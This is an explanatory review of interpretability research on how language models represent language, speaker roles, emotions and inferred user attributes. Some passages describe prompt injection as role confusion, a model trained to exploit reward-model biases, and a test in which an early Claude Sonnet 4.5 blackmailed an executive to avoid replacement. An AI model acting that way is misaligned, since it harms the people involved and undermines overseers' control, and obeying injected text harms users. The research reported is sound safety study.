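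Interventions on neurons give less consistent results. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different language. Setting the target language's neurons to their usual values changed the language in only 23% to 33% of cases, depending on how many neurons they altered. The best method switched off the source language's neurons and added the target language's usual activity to the existing values. It succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, and worked better for Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German than for languages that are probably rarer in the training data.

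A low success rate doesn't by itself show that language and content are inseparable. On the same model, the gated vectors of Deng and colleagues succeeded 78% to 97% of the time, although they were tested on fewer and mostly larger languages and on the easier task of continuing a text. Neurons that respond to several things at once may just be a poor way to control the output language. The entropy score selects neurons for being active in one language, but a neuron can be active in French text without influencing whether the model writes French.

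Two examples from Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that language neurons affect more than the choice of words. When they forced a Korean answer to a French question about the model's name, the model gave a common Korean name, Kim Minsu. When they forced a German answer to the Russian question "Where are you from?", it said it came from Germany. These are isolated examples, and the paper doesn't give the answers without intervention, so one can't tell how much the content changed. In the training text, though, people who write in German usually come from German-speaking countries, and a model that predicts text well should use that correlation. Translated sentences can't reveal this correlation, because translation changes the language but keeps the name and country the same.

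## Whose text the model takes itself to be reading

A chat application displays each message separately, but the model receives one continuous string of tokens that includes the user's question, the assistant's earlier replies and any web page the assistant has fetched. Software therefore inserts role tags, special markers that label each stretch of text by its source. The company that runs the model controls these markers, and if a user types one out, the software normally turns it into ordinary characters.

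Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, distinguish five roles, each with its own authority:

| Role | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company or developer | As instructions that outrank the user's |
| User | The person in the conversation | As requests to carry out within the system's limits |
| Reasoning | The model's private working | As its own thinking, whose conclusions it can act on |
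| Assistant | The model's replies | As its own earlier output |
| Tool | Web pages, files and other outside data | As information, never as orders |

Tags began as a way to format prompts. Ye and colleagues recount in a longer write-up that around 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?". People got answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. In ChatGPT, these labels later became tags that users couldn't edit.

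Researchers call the ranking of roles the instruction hierarchy. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the order is system, user, conversation history, tool. But a message can be part instruction and part data, and the same email returned by a tool can be information in one conversation and amount to a request in another, so a model has to interpret a message's content as well as its role tag.

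### A probe that learns only from tags

In ordinary chats, the writing style almost always matches the tag. Text inside user tags is usually questions and requests, while text inside reasoning tags reads like analysis and, in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, often begins "The user wants". A probe trained on such chats could score almost perfectly by detecting questions, so you couldn't tell from its score whether it had learned to detect the tag or the style. Position is another confound, since system text normally comes first.

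Ye and colleagues removed both confounds. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from two large collections of mostly web text and wrapped a separate copy of each passage in each of the five tags. This gave about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens, for each model. Because every passage appears once under every tag, a classifier that uses only the passage's words can't do better than chance, which is 20% for five roles.

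Many models put their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final reply always follows a block of reasoning. A probe could then recognise the assistant role by its distance from the reasoning tag. To prevent this, the researchers filled the block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

They then trained a linear classifier at each layer on the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. For an activation h, the probe computes

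P(role r) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (the sum of the same expression over all roles)

where w_r is a direction learned for role r and b_r is a constant. The researchers call the result for the user role "Userness", and likewise "Systemness", "Toolness" and, for reasoning, "CoTness", after "chain of thought". Unless they note otherwise, their readings come from the middle layers.

The probes were accurate on web text they hadn't seen. The model's activations therefore encode the tag even at tokens that come well after it and whose wording doesn't reveal the role. It isn't known whether the model copies this information from one token to the next or retrieves it from the tag each time.

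Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. This check is sensible, but it favors probes that respond to style as well as to tags, because style and tag agree in real conversations.

### Readings on real conversations

In the first, short conversation the researchers examined, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. They ran the probes on the conversation with its correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

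| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's replies, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the probes separated the roles well, scoring the user's messages only 3% as reasoning and the assistant's replies 5%. They did almost as well without tags. Reasoning placed inside user tags still scored only 2% as user text. The tags had a small effect on the user's own messages, which scored 7 points higher as user text inside user tags than with no tags.

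This evidence comes from one conversation in gpt-oss-20b, a model that suits the method. The researchers found that user text and assistant text separated well in every model they tested, but they write that reasoning is less often linearly separable and that gpt-oss-20b separates it especially well.

They also tested four models on 200 real conversations: gpt-oss-20b, the larger gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They kept the human messages and had each model write new replies, so that the assistant text would be in the model's own style. Then they wrapped whole conversations in tool tags. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% for the human messages, when it should have fallen to about zero if the tag determined the reading. Toolness never rose above 20%. Assistant text scored higher for its original role, at 85% to 98%. The pattern held across the layers.

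The tool tags did lower the Userness of user text, from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b and from 83.6% to 75.7% in Qwen3. In gpt-oss-20b, the odds implied by the average scores fell from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The probe has no category for text without a role, so its scores for the available roles always add up to 100%. A reasoning score of 83% on untagged text therefore means that reasoning is by far the best match among those roles, but the model may not treat the passage exactly as it treats tagged reasoning.

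For system text, position matters more than style. The researchers removed the tags from the 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% on Systemness, and the score fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The tagged system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

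The probe can't have learned this pattern from its training passages, where position didn't vary with the role. The model presumably learned it in its own training, where system messages come first and position and tag almost always match. If so, the model's training data had the same confound as a probe's training data when it comes from ordinary chats. The researchers tested only one model, and they note that training on system messages varies a lot between models.

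### One representation or two?

Ye and colleagues conclude that text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning both activate a single feature in the model, which means "this is my reasoning". The probe readings are compatible with that conclusion, but a linear probe can't establish it, because the probe measures an activation only along the directions it has learned.

Suppose that a reasoning tag shifts the activation by t = (1, 0) and a reasoning style shifts it by s = (1, 5). A probe with w = (1, 0) gives both the same score, since w · t = w · s = 1. But the two shifts point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2, and a probe that read the second coordinate would tell them apart. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call the two representations the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

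The training data also did little to train the probe to ignore style, because web pages rarely contain anything like a model's reasoning, and so few if any training passages had that style under another tag. The readings support the narrower claim that, along the directions that best separate the tags, style shifts the activations at least as far as the tags do. Any later layer that reads only those directions will confuse style with tags.

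A more direct test would place the same reasoning-style passages once under reasoning tags and once under user tags, then train a new probe to tell the two cases apart. If the new probe succeeded, the model would still represent the true source of the text, even where the first probe responds mostly to style.

It is unclear whether the model uses the directions that the probe reads. Mogford, who repeated the measurements on gpt-oss-20b and got broadly similar results, tested this by steering the model along the reasoning direction while it decided whether to comply with 16 requests. The steering changed the probe's readings but barely changed the decisions. Steering along a second direction, computed from the difference between cases where the model complied and cases where it refused, also had almost no effect. The steering was evidently too weak to change the decisions whichever direction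 was used, so the first result isn't evidence against the model using the reasoning direction.

Mogford then replaced the activations of a whole passage with those of the same content in a different style. This changed the model's decisions, but so did a random change of the same size. About 95% of the difference between the two styles lay outside the directions that the role probes measure, as with the style vector in the example above. In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the probe directions measure a downstream role representation and aren't the vector that causes the behaviour. The team's early steering results had looked good but weren't robust.

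The remaining evidence that models use these representations is correlational. Ye and colleagues found that prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in outside data, succeeds more often when the model misreads the role of the text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports the same correlation in two newer models, using an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' probes.

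Role readings also correlate with ordinary failures to follow the hierarchy. Ye and colleagues collected 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflict, and recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations before it answered. They used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction over the system's. This prediction scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens in the prompt. Something else could still determine both the reading and the model's behavior.

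### Which instruction wins

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied position, role and wording separately in purely behavioural experiments on 14 open models, with nearly 1.9 million replies. In one task, the model writes a response with named fields. The operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each specify a different style of capitals, hyphens or underscores for the names. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, followed the tool result.

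Among replies that followed one of two conflicting lines, 72% to 95% followed the first when both lines were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the researchers placed an operator's policy before a conflicting instruction, either in a real system message or in a user message with a written label naming its source. Every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, with reasoning on or off. One possible reason is that models expect their tasks to come from the user.

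Training seems to make a difference. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, all the Qwen models followed the later lines in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above users' messages, followed the policy in most cases where they acted at all. This is consistent with the finding that position governs Systemness in gpt-oss-20b, because the policy came first and so had both cues in its favour.

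Behaviour alone can't show whether a model misread the source of an instruction or read it correctly and then ignored the instruction hierarchy, because either would produce the same reply.

Reasoning explicitly about which instructions take priority helps somewhat. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B answered correctly in only 4.4% of tests with conflicting tool-use instructions when it replied immediately, and in 26.6% when it reasoned first. Adding a note about the ranking of roles raised this to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning on conflicts between system and user messages raised it to 38.7%. The training contained no tool messages, so the model generalised a little. But it scored 84% when the instructions agreed, so conflicts remained much harder.

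### Training models to keep roles apart

A model can pass tests of role separation without using the role tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained GPT-3.5 to give system messages priority, then tested it with an instruction that lifts an earlier restriction. The model should accept this instruction from the system and reject it from the user. Before the training, it refused 74% of requests when the instruction came from the system and 100% when it came from the user. Afterwards it refused more than 99% in both cases, because the training had taught it to reject a kind of sentence regardless of its source.

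To study the problem more cleanly, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material to work on. For instance, the system prompt is an instruction to classify a question by whether it calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?". The model should reply "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question.

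The model learned this, but partly by recognising types of task. When the researchers swapped the system and user texts, its replies hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed that but exposed another shortcut. The model treated whatever came first as the system's instruction. Placing a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction cut accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. Placing them after it did less harm.

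Those sentences also add meaning, so the researchers varied distance alone. They inserted meaningless tokens or changed the position IDs, the numbers a transformer uses for each token's position. Both had the same effect as the sentences. The further the instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. This agrees with the later Systemness readings, although those come from a different model.

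Wang and colleagues suspect that a tag at the boundary is too weak a signal compared with these shortcuts. Training the embeddings of the tag tokens hardly helped. Leaving a gap in the position IDs between the system and user tokens worked better. For example, if the last system token is number 8, the first user token is number 521 instead of 9. On one set of adversarial user messages, this raised Llama's accuracy from 33% to 62% and Gemma-2-9b-it's from 70% to 92%. But on another set, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 90% to 85%.

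The gap marks every token's role, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does so more directly. In an ordinary model, information about a token's role can reach it only through attention. In ASIDE, software that already has a record of each token's source rotates the starting vectors of all data tokens by 90 degrees. It divides each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces every pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The model then goes through normal fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks.

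The test for separation puts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is in the instruction part and ignores it when it is in the data part. Across six models, the rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, mostly without making the models less useful.

Probes help to explain the improvement. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe separates instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start. This is expected, since the rotation puts the information there, but the separation also stays high through the later layers. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them, also starts at 100% but falls to about the level of an ordinary model. In the ordinary model, a probe can separate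 the two reliably only after several layers. The prompts ruled out simple cues such as individual words, so even ordinary models seem to hold some information about a text's role beyond its vocabulary.

Zverev and colleagues also showed that the ASIDE model uses the signal. In prompts with a stray instruction in the data, they gave only that instruction's tokens the unrotated vectors. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often, although the words and their order were the same. This is stronger causal evidence than any of the role-probe results, but it comes only from single-turn exchanges with a model built to contain the signal.

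### The "can't answer" features

A model can also represent that it is in a conversation. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without speaker labels, and the model continued with "Pickleball", which was a guess because Batkin is not a known athlete. When they asked about Batkin's sport in the Human/Assistant format, the model apologised and wrote that it had no definitive record of him.

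The attribution graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features, which respond when the assistant lacks information or questions a premise. Features active on almost any Human/Assistant exchange feed directly into this group, so declining to answer seems to be the default in a conversation. For Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model writes "Basketball". For Batkin, features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features.

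To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes wrote words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". However, the interventions had to be strong relative to the features' natural activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline. The graph therefore probably captures only part of the mechanism. The interventions changed the features for names and answers, not the Human/Assistant features, so the evidence linking the conversation format to the default comes mainly from the graph.

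Another experiment at Anthropic better isolated the effect of the format. The researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward models that score answers during training. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short questions and statements in the Human/Assistant format, but on only one of the same 100 texts without that format. Suppressing this and related features lowered the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse to a poem, one of its habits, from about 48% to 12%.

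Here the wording of a question almost never activated the feature on its own, whereas Ye and colleagues found that wording mostly outweighed the tags. The two results are compatible because recognising that an assistant is expected to reply is a different task from working out who wrote a passage. A short, unlabelled question could come from a web page or a novel, and nothing in its style indicates that an assistant will answer it.

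## How the model keeps two speakers' emotions apart

Besides identifying who is speaking, a model may need to track that speaker's mood, which can outlast the words that reveal it. Someone who mentions losing a job and then asks about train times is presumably still upset while asking. Emotion is therefore a good test of whether a model continuously represents a fact about a speaker. The most direct published test is in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for representations of emotion concepts and took no position on whether the model feels anything.

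### Making an emotion vector

The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The prompt banned the word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

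v = (average over the stories about e) − (average over all emotions)

Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of what the topics and the story form contribute. To remove other confounds, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions p₁, p₂, … along which these vary most, enough to explain half of the variance. They then subtracted the part of each emotion vector that lies along those directions:

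v′ = v − (v · p₁)p₁ − (v · p₂)p₂ − …

This made the readings less noisy from token to token, though the main findings hold without it. Most readings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between prompts. As the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls. The overall arrangement of the vectors is weaker evidence of this. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, but the researchers expect that a simple model of word meanings would give a similar result.

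Steering shows that the vectors can change behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Without steering, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. (The final version recognises the scenario as a test too often to be useful here.) Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. The drop suggests that the model relies on something along this direction even without steering, although subtracting a fixed amount is a cruder test than removing the direction.

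The vectors also affect which activities the model prefers. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on a chess-style scale, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector predicted the model's preferences before steering.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories. The right emotion ranked first in 9 of 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it. In 19 of 24 tests with changing numbers, the reading moved in the expected direction. But the correlation for steering was −0.962, so vectors associated with liking an activity slightly lowered the ratings on average. Hong attributes this to Llama rating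 unsafe activities much lower under positive steering. The choice of layer might also matter, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers, and Hong steered at a single layer two thirds of the way up. Llama evidently has similar emotion vectors, but these results are poor evidence that it uses them in the same way.

Two other replications looked at how the vectors are arranged. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found correlations with pleasantness of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation with arousal, or emotional intensity, reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but only 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used stories written by Claude and cautions that its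 vectors capture emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. The same caution applies to the original study.

The evidence on how a model handles two speakers comes from a company's study of one of its own models. Neither Hong nor van der Ben and colleagues tested this.

### Whose emotion, on whose turn

A model could keep two speakers' emotions apart by having one set of directions for the user and another for the assistant. Alternatively, it could have one set for the current speaker and another for the other speaker. In the second case, the model's representation of the user's anger would switch directions whenever the turn changed.

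To find out which, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each a randomly chosen emotion, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. The random pairing is important because a sad user normally gets a sympathetic reply, which would make the two emotions hard to separate. The researchers then computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was:

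| | On the human's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The directions depend on whether an emotion belongs to the present speaker or the other speaker, rather than on which character has it. The vector for the human's anger on the human's turns is very similar to the one for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns, and the two other-speaker vectors also resemble each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so a probe along one barely responds to the other. The original story vectors are closer to the present-speaker set.

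The emotions are arranged in much the same way in both sets, so emotions that are close together in one are close together in the other. The model seems to have two copies of the same arrangement, each using different directions.

The researchers then replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic characters, and presented the dialogues either as plain transcripts or as a story the assistant was telling. The vectors hardly changed. The model therefore encodes emotions relative to the current speaker rather than tying them to the user or the assistant, although the researchers can't rule out a separate representation of the assistant's emotions that they missed. To work out that the user is angry, the model would have to combine this information with a representation of whose turn it is, such as the one role probes detect.

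If a probe for a user's anger is trained only on the user's turns, then on the assistant's turns it will respond to the assistant's anger and mostly miss the user's.

The other-speaker vectors are harder to interpret. While the assistant is speaking, its words show its own emotion, but evidence of the user's emotion has to come from earlier turns or from how the assistant reacts. Angry people often receive apologies, so a vector for "the other speaker is angry" could partly represent apologising.

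Steering experiments support this suspicion. When the researchers gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and added the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the model begged for help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user "You're safe", and with the other-speaker vector for "angry", it apologised. The present-speaker vectors most similar to the other-speaker vector for "angry" are "sorry" (a cosine similarity of 0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). These values are well below 1, so none of these reactions accounts for most of the vector.

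Some pairings are less kind, such as when the other speaker is nervous and the closest present-speaker emotions are "impatient" and "grumpy". Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tends to go with low arousal in the other (a correlation of −0.47), while the two speakers' pleasantness is almost uncorrelated (0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may be balancing the other speaker's intensity, as people often do in conversation. They also warn that the pattern might come from the dialogues, because the model that wrote them may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair. If so, assigning emotions at random would only partly remove the confound.

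### What happens when the turn changes

If the vectors follow the current speaker, their readings should change when the turn changes. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from the reply's. In one, the user complains that the last response was a waste of time. They compared the readings at a full stop near the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation between the two sets of readings was only 0.11. In all eight cases, the "loving" reading was higher at the colon.

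They then let the model write 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average over the reply, while readings at the user's full stop had a correlation of 0.59. So the reply's emotional tone is largely in place before its first word.

The researchers used only eight prompts and measured the emotion of the replies with the same vectors, without an independent judge. The three correlations are also barely compatible. If they all described the same emotions on the same prompts, and two were 0.11 and 0.87, the third could be at most about 0.59, which is the reported value. The correlations probably cover different sets of emotions.

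Another experiment tested whether the model keeps tracking an emotion through words that don't reveal it. In two versions of a message, a user married for ten years writes that things have been really "good" or really "hard" lately, then describes plans for an anniversary party in identical words. In the early layers, the "happy" reading differs mainly at the word that changes. In the late layers, a small difference persists through the description of the party and grows large at the colon before the reply.

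The words about the party are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from information in the earlier sentence that reaches those tokens. This doesn't show whether the model copies that information forward from token to token or retrieves it each time. The party also isn't a neutral topic, since a celebration means something different in a troubled marriage. A description of a train timetable would have been a stricter test.

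The emotion vectors don't always match the speaker's emotions. When a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector becomes more active during the user's message, though the user is not terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to the present text and to what comes next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends.

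The model also appears to retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again. In 16 short texts, two people feel different emotions, and a later sentence mentions both people again. At each later mention, the reading for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low.

### The search for a constant emotional state

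These vectors come from text that conveys emotion openly, so they could miss an emotional state that persists without being expressed. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, a logistic regression classifier, to detect such states. They used five kinds of text, each beginning with a preamble that describes a character's emotion. The classifier predicted which of 15 emotions the preamble described from the model's activations on the character's own turns. The table gives its accuracy on the 10% of texts held out from training, where chance is 6.7%.

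| What the character does after the preamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 82.6% |

The probe was more accurate on hidden emotions than on expressed ones. But in four of the five conditions, a model wrote the preamble and the character's words together, so the wording may contain clues to the true emotion. Without a baseline that predicts emotion from the text alone, we can't tell how much of the probe's accuracy comes from such clues.

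The neutral-topic condition is a cleaner test because the character's words should reveal little or nothing about the emotion. The researchers took commonsense dialogues without emotional content and generated only the preamble. Accuracy was still 38.6%, nearly six times chance, so information from the preamble evidently reaches the later tokens, at least when the preamble states the emotion outright.

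The probe failed when the researchers ran it on a large collection of natural documents. Its readings were very low, and the passages that scored highest contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training texts. They conclude that if the model has a constant emotional state for each character, it probably represents that state nonlinearly or holds it implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

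The second possibility is that the model stores a character's sadness without keeping it active at every token. This fits well with how emotion readings rise when a text mentions a person again. A model could then give a user consistently sympathetic replies by repeatedly reactivating similar emotion concepts.

The failed search is weaker evidence for storage because it could have other explanations. The preambles name the emotion, so the probe may have learned to detect a label near the top of the text. Few natural documents have such a label, and in most, readers have to infer how a character feels from events. The single classifier also had to cover five quite different situations and may have learned separate cues for each.

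The lack of emotion in the highest-scoring passages is also ambiguous evidence, because a probe for unexpressed emotion should respond to passages that show no sign of it if earlier text established how the character feels. The very low readings are clearer evidence against the probe. Blocking attention to the preamble while the character speaks, and checking whether the character's behaviour changes, would test storage more directly.

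The researchers also looked for hidden emotions by averaging activations over dialogues in which a character conceals one emotion behind another, grouped by the concealed emotion. The resulting vector for concealed anger responded most to remarks such as "I am not angry" in situations where anger would be natural. Steering a frightened character with the corresponding vector for fear made him insist that he wasn't afraid of anything. These vectors have little in common with the ordinary emotion vectors, and steering with them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. The researchers call them "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent the act of deflecting an emotion, with no sign of a lasting state behind it.

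A study of smaller models found what looks like the opposite result. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B reply to emotional messages in up to 512 tokens. They trained a probe to identify the user's original emotion from the activations at any point in the reply and the number of tokens generated so far. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The probe was a small neural network, so it could also have picked up nonlinear representations that a linear probe would miss.

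But the wording of the reply alone may explain this. Zhang and Zhong note that an assistant tends to stay calming or sympathetic for a long time after an angry or fearful message, but acknowledges good news briefly and moves on. A probe could therefore infer the user's emotion from the tone of the reply at each point. To check, one could train a classifier on only the text of the replies and see whether its accuracy for each emotion falls at the same rate as the probe's.

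## What the model infers about the user

People seldom mention their age or education when they ask an assistant for help, but it may infer both from what they ask and how they write, and adapt its answers. In 2024, researchers reported that probes could read these facts from a model's activations almost perfectly. Later work found that the users' wording could explain nearly all of that accuracy, and that similar probes do much worse on conversations with real people.

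### Probes trained on role-played users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. To build a dashboard that would show people how a chatbot had classified them, they needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. No suitable collection of real conversations existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 artificial ones. A typical instruction specified a male user and asked for a conversation that reflected his gender.

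The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on activations from different tokens. For a reading probe, they added an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its last word. For a control probe, they took the activation at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model answers. Each probe learned a direction w that separates one group of users from all the others.

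To steer the model, they added a multiple of w to its activations at layers 20 to 29 while it generated an answer. For each attribute, they prepared 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had the model answer each one twice, steered towards two contrasting groups. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the groups, where guessing would be correct half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
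|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of control probe | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes steered better. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes learned from activations that prepare the model for many different requests, while the reading probes learned from a single task, naming the attribute. A reading direction for "female" may therefore partly mean "about to write the word female", which would do little to change the hairstyle the model recommends. When the researchers let the model finish the added sentence, it named the right gender 86% of the time, so the reading probe could detect an answer the model was already preparing.

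When a user message asked Llama-2-Chat to guess the user's gender, the model declined in 88% of conversations. In one case that the researchers examined layer by layer, the intermediate layers favoured the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

Steering sometimes changed the facts in an answer as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights.

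### What the wording alone reveals

The role-playing instructions told the models to make the attribute show, so it may be predictable from the wording alone. Garg measured how predictable it is, using classifiers given only which words, word pairs and short letter sequences a conversation contains. The first row of the table gives the classifiers' accuracy. The normalised scores U that follow give each probe's improvement over that accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement. The released data contain no education conversations written by Llama-2-Chat.

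| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Words of the user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, tested on Llama-2-Chat's | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |
| Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's | 0.93 | 0.77 | – | 0.97 |
| U, reading probe | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
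| U, control probe | −0.78 | −0.09 | −1.17 | −0.43 |

The probes do about as well as counting words. Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the text-only floor, and every control probe scores below the floor. The normalised scores (U) mean little here because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08. For age, U is 0.11 even though the reading probe and the floor both round to 0.98.

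Classifiers predict the attributes as well from the user's turns as from the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the imagined user writes and not only in how the assistant responds. Garg also attributes part of the cue to the style of the model that wrote the conversations, since accuracy falls to between 0.76 and 0.90 when a classifier trained on one model's conversations is tested on the other's. This explanation doesn't work well for gender. A classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reaches only 0.77 on them, so changing the writer barely lowers accuracy. The drop is about 5 points for age and 7 for socioeconomic status.

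Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reading probes generally rose with depth, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But the probes read the model's state at the last word of the added sentence, which is always the same, so even information about which words appeared earlier has to reach that position through attention. A probe that detected only vocabulary would therefore also improve over the first layers.

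Garg points out that the published accuracies can't establish that Llama-2-Chat represents its user's attributes, though it may still do so.

### How far steering answers the objection

Adding a control direction changed the model's answers in nearly every case, so the direction must affect something the model uses when it writes. But that may not be a judgement about the user. Role-played older adults presumably write about retirement and grandchildren more than adolescents do, so a direction fitted to their messages could partly represent those subjects. If adding it made the model suggest gentler hobbies, GPT-4 would match the answer to the older user whether or not the model had represented anyone's age.

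The answer about Hawaii looks more like a judgement of what the user can afford. Still, it is a single example, and text about cheap travel may just mention direct flights less often.

Chen and colleagues also never removed directions, only added them, so it remains open whether the model relies on them. If it does, removing the age direction should make its replies to clearly elderly and clearly young users more alike.

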